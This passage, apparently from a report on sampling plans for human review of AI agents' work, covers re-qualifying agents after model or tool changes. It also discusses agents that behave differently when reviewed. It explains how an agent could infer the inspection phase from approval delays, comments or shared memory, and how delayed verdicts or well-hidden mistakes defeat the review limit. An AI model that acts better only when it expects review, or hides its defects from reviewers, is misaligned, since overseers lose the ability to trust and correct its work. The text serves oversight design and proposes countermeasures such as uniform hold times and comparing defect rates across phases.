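With a single plan, a good agent qualifies for sampling early enough for the company to benefit. If each of 20 task classes has its own plan, the next model arrives when the reviewer is only halfway through the inspections needed to qualify them all. More reviewers would help with the large classes, but classes with only five tasks a week would stay under full inspection for about as long as the company used the model.

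Prompts and settings can change even more often. Anthropic made and reversed its three changes within seven weeks. If an agent with a 1% error rate had to restart the sampling plan every week, the reviewer would check about 130 of its 500 weekly tasks instead of 78. A company can reduce this work by making several small changes at once, but then it's harder to tell which one caused a problem.

The company can also introduce changes gradually, as Anthropic now plans to do for any change that might make its agent less capable. If the new version gets a tenth of the tasks, the reviewer can check all 50 of them each week, and a version with a 1% error rate qualifies in a little over a week. The old version does the remaining work, and the company keeps a separate count for it. The reviewer has no time left to check that work, so the company needs a second reviewer during the changeover.

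Restarting the count works only if the company knows that something has changed. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, a provider can replace the tool's description during a session. Xu and colleagues also cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. The company can record the model, prompt and tool versions with each task, but it still needs random checks to catch unannounced changes.

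### Agents that may behave differently under review

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that AI models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals.

Recognising a test is different from knowing that someone will review a piece of real work. If the reviewer chooses tasks at random after the agent has finished them, nothing in the tasks can reveal which ones she will review. But the agent might tell which phase the plan is in. During full inspection, every task waits for approval and may receive comments, while in the sampling phase most tasks go out immediately. An agent with a memory could notice this difference, and agents that share a memory could pass it on.

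The change in behaviour could be unintentional. Frequent comments might remind the agent of the requirements during screening, so the quality of its work drops once the comments become rare.

The running plan's unrestricted limit of 15% covers both possibilities, because it allows for perfect work during full inspection and only defective work during sampling. The limit holds whatever the agent's motives are and however it recognises the phase, as long as the agent can't predict the random draws and the reviewer reaches a correct verdict on each task before the next one comes up.

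If verdicts arrive 500 tasks late, 459 defects can go out in a cycle of 560 tasks, a rate of 82% (own calculation). The limit also fails if the reviewer misses defects, and she could miss many if an agent hid its mistakes well.

Like the AOQL, the unrestricted limit does not measure how serious the defects are. A company with good reason to suspect its agent should choose a plan with a lower unrestricted limit, such as Wald and Wolfowitz's, and review every task that could do severe damage.

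For other agents, the company can make the phase harder to recognise by holding every task for the same length of time, whether or not anyone reviews it, and by returning comments in batches at fixed intervals. Both measures slow the work, and batching also delays the agent's chance to learn from its mistakes.

The reviewer can also compare the defect rates she finds in screening and sampling, each totalled over many cycles. If defects are independent, the two rates should be about equal. If they come in bursts, the rate is usually higher in screening, because she starts to check everything just after a burst has begun. For an agent with a 10% error rate and bursts averaging ten defects, she would find defects in about 20% of the tasks she checks in screening and 6% of those she checks in sampling (own calculation). A clearly lower rate in screening would be unusual and would give the company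 reason to ask whether the agent works differently when it expects review.
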